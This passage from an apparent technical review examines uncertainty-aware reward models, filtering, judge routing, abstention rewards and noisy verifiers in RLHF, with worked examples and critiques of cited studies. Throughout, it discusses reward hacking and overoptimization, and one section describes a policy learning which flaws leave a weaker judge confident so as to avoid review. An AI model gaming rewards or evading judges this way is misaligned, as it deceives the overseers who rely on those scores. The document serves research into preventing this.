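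On summaries, most of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference answers. It led plain PPO by 57 points, but led a version of PPO that also used reference answers by only 16. AdvPO without reference answers also lost to full AdvPO by 57 points, so the adversary alone may have added little there. On conversations, giving PPO the reference answers hardly changed AdvPO's lead, which went from 11 points to 10.5. The leads of 16 and 10.5 points have standard errors of about 10 and 5 points, so the evidence for a benefit from uncertainty is suggestive at best.

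Zhang and colleagues also used different rules to choose the final PPO and AdvPO policies. For PPO, they took the policy with the highest validation reward, which favors overoptimized policies if that reward comes from the proxy. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Some of AdvPO's benefit may therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop, which could also be done with plain PPO.

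### Predicting a variance from ratings

A reward model can also learn to output its own uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, use a head with two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, for each of several qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They train it on numerical ratings, not on binary choices. For one rating, the loss is, apart from a constant,

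log s + (rating − μ)² / (2s²)

If similar answers received ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the loss is lowest at a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.67. This variance is aleatoric because it describes disagreement among the ratings, so a thousand times as many ratings with the same spread would leave it at 0.67. The loss also does not constrain the variance predicted for an answer unlike any in the data, so the head may predict a high or a low one.

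Heads that output quantiles have the same limitation. Dorka's quantile reward model learns quantiles of the ratings, as UARM does before its conformal step. More data makes those quantiles more accurate, but they still describe the spread of the ratings.

Lou and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by training three of these models and taking the largest gap between their scores. The gap was much larger on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. The paper lists three unfamiliar inputs, all multiplication problems with correct answers, so a penalty for uncertainty would have lowered the reward for correct answers.

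They also tried a second loss. It draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating, which on average equals (rating − μ)² + s². Since any spread adds to the loss, training shrinks s for every answer, and it fell to about 0.01. RewardBench accuracy depended on the loss and on which existing reward model they started from:

| Version | Skywork | FsfairX |
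|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary head, no variance | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Mean and variance, likelihood loss | 91.7% | 87.6% |
| Mean and variance, random-score loss | 92.9% | 89.9% |

The most accurate version has almost no variance left, and the version that models disagreement ranks answers slightly worse than an ordinary head. The gain in accuracy therefore did not come from a useful uncertainty estimate. The random scores may have made training more robust, and the most accurate version also averaged the weights of two trained models.

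The policy experiments give better evidence about uncertainty because they keep the reward model the same and change how the pipeline uses its variance. Using the likelihood version, Lou and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and had GPT-4 compare it with the starting model. Without a penalty, the policy won 60.2% of the time. Penalizing answers whose variance exceeded a threshold raised the win rate at all three thresholds tested, and the loosest worked best. They also trained policies with DPO over several rounds. Training on every preference pair made the policy worse, but training on only the less uncertain half made it better than a policy trained with the recommended reward model. These experiments compared finished policies and did not measure when true reward began to fall.

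### Predicting a variance from binary choices

Sun and colleagues' method, PURM, uses ordinary comparisons to train a head that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. PURM predicts preferences by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible gaps between two answers' rewards. If the average gap is 1, the predicted preference for the first answer is 73% when the gap has no spread and 65% when its standard deviation is 2. This spread raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.43 when the annotator chooses the first answer, and lowers it from 1.31 to 1.04 when the annotator chooses the second. Training therefore reduces the variance where the model predicts choices correctly and increases it where choices contradict the model.

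If 65% of people choose the first answer, a reward gap of 0.61 with no spread fits just as well as a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Data from a single pair cannot distinguish these explanations, however many people compare it. The head must therefore learn about variance from patterns across many pairs and from the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. As with ratings, collecting more votes on a pair makes the estimate of disagreement more precise but does not reduce the disagreement itself.

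The code printed in the April 2025 version of the paper averages the logarithm of the probability, whereas this derivation takes the logarithm of the average probability. With the printed code, a standard deviation of 2 raises the loss on a wrong prediction from 1.31 to about 1.64, and the loss is always lowest when the spread is zero. If the experiments used this code, training would have shrunk every variance, as with Lou and colleagues' random-score loss. The remaining variance might then reflect how familiar an answer was, since training would have had less chance to shrink it on unusual inputs. This could help explain why PURM's uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and foreign languages than on ordinary chat.

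PURM bases its penalty on how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier answers, rather than directly on the variance. It measures each overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts 10 times the average overlap from the mean reward. This penalty can be too small for answers with unusually high scores. Suppose the earlier answers all have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of only 0.52. The second answer therefore receives a smaller penalty, although its standard deviation is three times as large.

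Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 8-billion-parameter reward models. They trained these proxy reward models on half of the preference data and used the other half to train a reward model that simulated the true reward. With an ordinary proxy, the simulated true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five delayed the decline slightly, while PURM delayed it until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. PURM's average uncertainty rose early in the run and then fell, rather than rising steadily toward the decline.

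Without the penalty, PURM was only slightly better than the ordinary reward model, so a more accurate mean does not explain most of the delay. With a penalty weight of 100 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The penalty clearly mattered, but it depends on the means as well as the variances. Giving every answer the same variance and leaving the rest of the penalty formula unchanged would show whether the learned variances contributed anything.

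### A Bayesian model without a penalty

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian methods mainly to change what the reward model learns. Its model, BNRM, describes each answer by the non-negative strengths of many factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these strengths, with non-negative weights that are the same for all answers.

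Suppose a reward model has three factors that represent clear steps, politeness and length. If an answer's strengths on these factors are 2, 1 and 3, and the factors' weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, its reward is 1.9. Length adds nothing because its weight is 0. In practice, the factors have no labels, and the model learns them from comparisons. The strengths and weights both have probability distributions. Training balances the likelihood of the human choices against a KL penalty for moving these distributions away from a prior. The prior gives small values higher probability, so many factors should end up with almost no influence.

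The distributions over the strengths are meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the distributions over the shared weights are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. But the paper describes no deduction from the reward score for either kind in its policy experiments. If BNRM reduces overoptimization, it is probably because its scores depend less on misleading features.

The held-out results fit this explanation. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, BNRM reached 74.2% accuracy on test pairs from the same source, compared with 68.8% for the plain loss and 69.9% for an ensemble. On RewardBench, the figures were 72.5%, 64.5% and 65.2%. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the plain loss. In a best-of-n experiment, the plain reward model showed overoptimization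 as KL divergence grew, while BNRM remained consistent with the gold model.

The evidence from PPO is much weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains over the starting models of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for almost all the first policy's gain. One of them, the trivia test TriviaQA, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, which may reflect a change in how the policy presents its answers, since PPO is unlikely to teach it so many facts. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods score higher than BNRM when the averages are recomputed from the individual scores.

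Duan and colleagues also compared the first policy with its starting model on prompts from Arena Hard. The trained policy won 50% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and lost 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. The training improved the answers, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with a plain reward model, which might also have improved them.

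### Confidence learned from examples

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that adapts to example comparisons in its input, which show what counts as better. For each new answer, the model outputs a utility and a confidence value. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' utilities into the mean probability that one is preferred to the other. The two confidence values determine how tightly a Beta distribution over this probability concentrates around the mean.

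The loss combines the expected log-probability of the human choice with a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution. The weight of this penalty is λ/N, so more examples permit more confidence. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair has one best solution:

average preference = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

concentration = 2 + N/λ

With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the best average is 98.8% and the best concentration is 82. The model therefore has no incentive to push a preference to 100%, which the paper describes as protection against overoptimization. But the best concentration is the same for every pair. If only 80% of annotators prefer an answer, the best average falls to 79.3%, while the best concentration is still 82. At the optimum, the confidence therefore doesn't reflect disagreement about a pair or a lack of data on it. The theorem also applies only to training pairs, so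 it doesn't limit the utility of a new answer that a policy discovers.

For reinforcement learning, the method multiplies an answer's utility by its confidence, which brings back the problem of arbitrary offsets. Suppose two answers have utilities of 1.0 and 1.5 and confidences of 2 and 1. Their rewards are 2.0 and 1.5, so the first answer ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both utilities would leave every predicted preference unchanged, but the rewards would become −4.0 and −1.5, and the second answer would rank higher.

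Hong and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on 500 problems. They gave their 4-billion-parameter reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Exact check of the final answer | 50.4% |
| Plain reward model, 8 billion parameters | 51.4% |
| Adaptive reward model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
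| Adaptive reward model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the best result could have beaten the plain reward model by chance. The version with the stronger KL penalty scored slightly below the plain model, so the results don't support the idea that this penalty protects the policy. The experiment also did not test utility alone as the reward, so any gain could come from the examples rather than the confidence.

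An ablation on fixed data gives clearer evidence for the KL penalty. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the example preferences and checked whether the model reversed its judgments equally often. With 32 examples, the average error was 26 percentage points for a plain loss trained with examples, 25 for the new loss without the KL penalty, and 10 with it. The penalty made the model follow mixed examples more closely, which is useful when developers want to adjust a reward model without retraining it. The ablation does not test whether the reward model becomes less confident when a policy finds an answer that the reward model overrates.

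## Withholding a reward or asking a stronger judge

Most of the methods covered so far lower a doubtful score and then train on it. A pipeline can also drop the sample, shrink the update it causes, or replace the score with one from a more reliable judge. Dropping the sample or shrinking its update takes almost no extra compute, but adds no information about which answer is better. A stronger judge adds that information, but the developer has to run a large model during training.

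### What dropping a sample does to training

Filtering has had less study than penalties. The introduction to *RewardUQ* cites six papers that penalize uncertain samples and two that filter them.

In GRPO, the effect of dropping an answer depends on when the pipeline drops it. The first section's four answers had scores of 2.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and advantages of +1.64, −0.15, −0.45 and −1.04. Suppose the score of 2.1 is unreliable. If the pipeline sets only that answer's advantage to zero, the update still makes the other three less likely. The probability they lose goes to all other possible answers, including the doubtful one. If the pipeline instead removes the doubtful answer before computing the mean and standard deviation, the other three advantages become +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34, so training encourages two answers it would otherwise have discouraged.

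Filtering also changes the mix of prompts the policy learns from. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the reward model is uncertain about 5% of the answers to easy prompts and 40% of the answers to hard ones. After filtering, easy prompts make up 61% of the data. If true quality averages 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones, the average over the remaining answers is 0.645 instead of 0.60, although the policy has not improved.

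*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports a probable case of this with a different kind of filter. In asynchronous training, an answer may come from an older version of the policy than the one being trained, and the filter preferentially drops the answers that lag furthest behind. On mathematics problems, a run with this filter reached a higher training reward than a run without delays. But prompts that the policy often got wrong tended to have the largest lags, so the reward may have been higher partly because the filter left easier data.

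Within a single prompt, an uncertainty filter favors familiar answers. If the policy finds a new way to solve a problem and the reward model was trained on no similar comparisons, the filter drops the answer whether it is excellent or wrong. This limits both how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors and how far it can improve. Developers can check for both biases by recording how many samples the filter drops for each kind of prompt and by measuring quality on a fixed set of prompts without the filter.

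Filters that drop groups whose answers all get the same reward do not have this problem. The advantages in such a group are zero, so it has no effect on the reward part of the update. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that replacing these groups with new ones leaves the expected reward update per generated answer unchanged. A group with uncertain scores would usually have produced a nonzero update, so dropping it changes what the policy learns.

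Shrinking an update is a milder form of filtering. Pan and colleagues shrink GRPO advantages according to the width of a conformal interval, and Singha divides estimated values by a measure of disagreement. Uncertain samples then count for less but stay in training, so the bias toward easy prompts and familiar answers remains, though it is weaker than with filtering.

### Whether an advantage would keep its sign

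The sign of an answer's advantage determines whether its term in the update makes the answer more or less likely. The method of Ono and colleagues, introduced in the section on ensembles, therefore weights each answer by how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign.

Their reward model scores an answer by multiplying its embedding h by the output weights w. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage is w'(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average embedding. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε times the distance between h and h̄, so the smallest change that could bring the advantage to zero has length |advantage| / distance, which is the radius given earlier.

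The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, which gives the advantage's worst value under changes of length up to ε. It sets ε from the radii in each batch. At a setting of 0.4, for example, it reverses the updates for the 40% of answers with the smallest radii, which is a much stronger intervention than dropping them.

On summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method had a win rate of 60.0% under the gold model, compared with 47.0% for AdvPO and 40.4% for a method that regularizes the reward model's training. The regularization method did better in one of the six settings, with 78.3% against 66.0%. The 1-billion-parameter result varied little with the number of answers per prompt. The win rate was 54.7% with 4 answers, 60.0% with 8 and 57.4% with 16, compared with 21% to 26% for uncorrected training.

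Ono and colleagues also tracked the gold reward during training, so their results show directly whether the policy overoptimized the proxy. Without the correction, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell toward 50% as the KL divergence grew, and the gold reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With the correction, accuracy stayed around 60% and the gold reward did not collapse. The uncorrected run's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, but this peak was below the corrected run's final value, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched the correction. When they reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, however, both versions collapsed.

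The radius covers only changes to the output layer, but it also predicted how often the sign stayed the same when the researchers perturbed the whole reward model. The rank correlation was 0.72, and the relationship remained stable during training. On the starting policy, answers with larger radii also agreed with the gold model more often.

The sign of an advantage can be wrong even if small changes to w don't flip it. If the reward model greatly overrates an answer, both the advantage and the radius are large. With a distance of 2 and ε of 0.2, an advantage of 3.0 has a radius of 1.5 and a multiplier of 0.87, which reduces it only to 2.6. The method also treats all changes to w of the same length as equally plausible, even those that the human comparisons rule out. Ono and colleagues note that a large error on one answer shifts the group mean and can flip the signs of the other answers'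 advantages. The gains were largest with the smallest training set, 116,000 comparisons, and shrank as the data grew.

### A reward model that can call for help

Dropping or shrinking a reward cannot correct a ranking that the reward model consistently gets wrong. The hard subset of the RM-Bench benchmark contains many such rankings, because it tests whether a model can notice small differences in content despite misleading differences in style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of its time, scored 46.6% on this subset, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 78.9%.

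R1 was too slow to judge every pair of answers during training, so in October 2025 Xu and colleagues combined it with a fast 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6,766 human comparisons. They called R1 only for pairs the fast model was uncertain about. The fast model is the pairwise model mentioned earlier, which avoids arbitrary offsets by outputting the gap between two answers' rewards.

Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. The layer multiplies the pair's embedding by fixed random numbers, adds random shifts and takes cosines, which gives 4,096 features φ. Two pairs with similar embeddings get similar features. The raw gap is a learned weighted sum of these features. After training, one more pass over the comparisons computes a covariance matrix Σ for the weights, much as in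 the Bayesian linear head. The uncertainty and the final gap are

u = √(1 + 10 × φ'Σφ)

gap = raw gap / u

For a familiar pair, φ'Σφ might be 0.01, so u is 1.05. A raw gap of 2 then becomes 1.9, which gives a preference of 87%. For an unfamiliar pair with φ'Σφ at 0.11, u is 1.45, the gap becomes 1.4 and the preference is 80%. If the developer sets the threshold for u at 1.40, the familiar pair keeps the fast model's preference and the unfamiliar pair goes to R1.

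Xu and colleagues use u for routing because it is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty. A raw gap near zero may mean that people disagree about the pair, which a stronger judge cannot settle. A large u means that the training comparisons provide little information about similar pairs, so a judge with broader knowledge may do better. But the raw gap can also be near zero when the fast model misses an error that R1 would detect. The experiments compare routing by u only with random routing, so they do not show that u works better than choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps.

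### Accuracy for the same number of judge calls

The random baseline sent the same number of pairs to R1 but chose them by chance.

| Benchmark and share sent to R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench, 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
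| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench, 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench's hard subset, sending 44.1% of all pairs to R1 raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%, compared with 59.1% for random routing.

Counting calls slightly overstates the advantage of uncertainty routing, because R1 takes longer on pairs where the fast model is uncertain. But uncertainty routing still did better than random routing in about the same time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

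The fast model also made many mistakes on pairs where its uncertainty was lower. By a rough calculation from the RM-Bench results, R1 was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the fast model on the most uncertain 44% of pairs, and about 11 points more accurate on the rest. The uncertainty estimate did not help on RewardBench's safety questions, where uncertainty routing scored 90.0% and random routing scored 91.6% with 42.5% of all pairs sent to R1.

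Other studies have found similar savings on fixed benchmarks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cheap judge that passes a case to GPT-6 when its highest label probability is below 0.9. The judge sent 34% of cases to GPT-6 and kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of the fee. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a small network to decide which comparisons need a judge that reasons. The network beat random choice at the same compute budget. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a single reward model writes out its reasoning only when its parallel attempts at an answer fail to converge. None of these results shows what happens when a policy trains against the combined system.

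### From verdicts to policy updates

Xu and colleagues did train policies, using an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group. With four answers, the advantage of answer i is

advantage = (1/3) × sum over the other answers j of gap(i, j)

Wherever u exceeds the threshold, R1's verdict replaces the fast model's gap, with a win counting as +2, a tie as 0 and a loss as −2. For the four scores used earlier, the first answer's gaps are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, so its advantage is their mean, +1.47. The last answer's advantage is −0.93. Suppose the pipeline sends only the comparison between these two answers to R1, and R1 picks the last one. The first answer's advantage falls to +0.20 and the last answer's rises to +0.33, so training now reinforces the lowest-scoring answer most.

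The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 19,456 prompts. Language models judged the results on three benchmarks. The first two give win rates against versions of GPT-4, with the second adjusted for length. The third, MT-Bench, gives a rating out of 10.

| Training and share of pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
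| Fast model only | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| At random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| By uncertainty, 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| At random, 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| By uncertainty, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| At random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons. But the Arena-Hard scores have 95% confidence intervals of about two points on each side, and the best result is only 1.7 points above training with the fast model alone. Sending 6.4% of pairs to R1 at random lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points, although R1 is the more accurate judge. Chance could therefore explain differences of this size.

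Routing may therefore have improved the policy slightly, but the experiment does not show that it reduced overoptimization. Xu and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track proxy and true reward during training. There may also have been little overoptimization to reduce, because training made only one pass through the prompts and used a KL penalty.

### When the stronger judge is wrong

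R1 alone misjudged about 8% of RewardBench pairs, 12% of RM-Bench pairs and 21% of the hard subset. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, it scored 95.5% and the fast model scored 95.8%, but routing 42.5% of all pairs to R1 raised the combined score to 98.3%. The two models evidently make different mistakes, so combining them can help even where R1 is no more accurate on average.

The training method scores every win R1 declares as +2, which corresponds to a preference of 88%, whether the choice was obvious or R1 nearly called a tie. If R1 picks the wrong winner, one answer's advantage is 1.33 points too high and the other's is 1.33 points too low. For future work, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's own uncertainty. They also suggest having people label the most uncertain pairs and adding those labels to the reward model's training data.

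A judge's average accuracy may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the cases it meets in training. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used a language model to judge attempts at landing a simulated spacecraft on the left side of a site. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs that contrasted left with right. Early in training, almost every attempt was a crash, and the judge's comparisons between crashes agreed with the true objective only 60% to 69% of the time. Uncertainty routing could cause the same problem because it selects for unusual cases.

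Calibration can also fail on hard cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics with a reward based on a 27-billion-parameter judge's probability that each answer was correct. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The paper proposes recalibrating the judge on a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. So far, it has tested the reward on only this one policy, with a single random seed.

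In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a low-compute AI judge that evaluates most of a policy's outputs and should "seek out further guidance when needed". They want its uncertainty calibrated against the most reliable oversight available, such as people who have AI help in finding flaws. Cases could pass through several levels, from a low-compute filter that catches almost every problem but raises many false alarms to slower, more precise judges.

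Shah and colleagues point out that judges made from general-purpose language models are not automatically calibrated, and that a policy may behave adversarially if it can tell it is being judged. A policy that learned which flaws leave the weaker judge confident could avoid review. The paper describes its approach as a research agenda and includes no experiment on the judge it proposes.

### Rewarding the policy for saying "I don't know"

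Reward abstention deals with doubts about the score. A developer can also train the policy to abstain when it doubts its own answer, even if the score is perfectly reliable. A common rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the policy's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) on average, so it pays to answer when

p > L / (1 + L)

The policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if L = 1, and more than 75% likely if L = 3. Several 2026 studies found that training may not produce this behavior.

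Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 questions that it could still answer correctly at least 94% of the time. The penalty for wrong answers to hard questions had made the model less likely to answer any question. If a is the probability of answering, the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty contain the factor a(1 − a), which is nearly zero once the model almost always abstains. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so the collapse looks like progress. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

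GRPO can also change the confidence threshold for answering. If seven of eight samples abstain, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, for every value of L. The policy therefore learns to answer whenever p is above 50%, even if the developer chose L to require 80%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that the outcome depended largely on the model's average success rate. Their model solved 70% of the grade-school math problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was about 2.3. Below that penalty the model kept answering, and at about four times that penalty both runs collapsed into abstaining. In related tasks that guaranteed a reward for an unverifiable claim, such as "this program is correct", training could lead the model to make that claim almost every time.

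Other rewards for abstention have worked better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the advantage of abstaining on questions where most attempts fail and lowers it where most succeed. At full strength, this improved abstention on 17 of 31 test sets and barely changed average accuracy, but at 30% strength both measures collapsed. Each result came from one training run.

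Che and colleagues avoid the problem by making the policy answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward combines correctness with the accuracy of the reported confidence. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered once the threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

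## Trust set by domain: what developers report

Developers can also set trust for a whole domain, such as mathematics, or a source of reward, such as user ratings. They can replace a learned score with an automatic check, change the score's weight, or cap it. But a source that is reliable on average can still contain errors that a policy learns to exploit.

### Automatic checks and learned scores

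According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules "wherever possible" to score V3's answers during training because it considered them resistant to manipulation. A program compared answers to some mathematics problems with the known result and ran code against test cases. A learned reward model judged free-form answers against a reference and scored creative writing without one.

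*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a model whose reward for reasoning tasks was the sum of an accuracy check and a format check, weighted equally. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for these tasks because it had observed that such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". A later stage of R1's training added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, alongside rules for reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

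*GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of three reward sources: rules, outcome reward models that output a score, and generative reward models. Its developers consider rules precise but limited to what a rule can express, and outcome reward models efficient and low in variance but more open to reward hacking. These are judgments about kinds of reward, not measured uncertainties for each one. A developer may use numerical estimates without publishing them, so their absence from a description is not evidence that training didn't use them.

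### How often the checks are wrong

Automatic checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in rewards based on these checks. When rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Many of these errors come from formatting. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

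Unit tests for code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of three learned reward models after converting their scores to pass or fail. The table combines its figures with two from the survey. The last column is Youden's J, the pass rate for correct answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

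| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath 7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B reward model, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

These rates may not hold during training. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to them, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

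### Correcting a checker with known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula removes the average error from a pass-or-fail reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false failure rate)

If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, the denominator is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A pass then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a failure gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, although any single answer's reward is still wrong.

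This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which cancels any shift or positive rescaling that the whole group shares. If one of four answers passes, the raw rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each failure. The corrected rewards are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. Their mean is 0.21 and their standard deviation is 0.62, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The correction changes the advantages only if error rates differ within a group, for example because the checker rejects correct answers more often when they are written as fractions than as decimals.

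Standardization also cancels trust weights that a developer applies to the raw scores in a domain. Halving every legal score before standardization leaves the legal advantages unchanged, so to halve the influence of legal prompts, the developer must multiply their advantages by 0.5 after standardization.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor. They subtract the variance caused by checker errors from the variance of the corrected rewards to estimate the variance of true correctness. If a prompt has many answers and half are correct, the checker above passes 45% of them. Ordinary GRPO then gives a passing answer an advantage of +1.11, while the corrected version gives it (1.29 − 0.5)/0.5, or +1.57.

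This correction gives more weight to an unreliable domain. Checker errors shrink the average update, and the correction restores its size by scaling up the advantages, which also magnifies the random part. The correction suits a developer who wants unbiased updates, but one who fears that the checker's errors are exploitable would scale the advantages down.

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If the same error rates apply to all prompts, this has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty's weight from β to β × J and raising the learning rate. For the checker above, β would fall by 30%. Any improvement might therefore come from the weaker KL penalty, which a developer could test by lowering β directly, without estimating error rates.

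In experiments with Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues found gains of 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. With ordinary GRPO and the Llama reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction and 79.1% with both the corrected reward and the new divisor. A third run, with the corrected reward and the ordinary divisor, reached only 72.8%, which the researchers take as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. But by their own argument, the third run should have had the same advantages as the uncorrected one, so the 3.7-point difference probably reflects random variation between runs. That variation is larger than the method's apparent gain of 2.6 points. In a separate test with simulated errors, the two equivalent versions differed by only 0.3 points.

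*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies its corrections after standardization. One version needs only the false failure rate, which a small language model estimates during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the simulated errors depended on answer format. With real checkers, the gains over a plain rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

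### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how GRPO behaves when a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and learns to produce wrong answers if J is negative. In the derivation, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy if there is no KL penalty, and errors affect only the speed of learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems reproduced the change of direction at J = 0. In a finite run with J = 0.3, however, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false failures and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% for a perfect checker.

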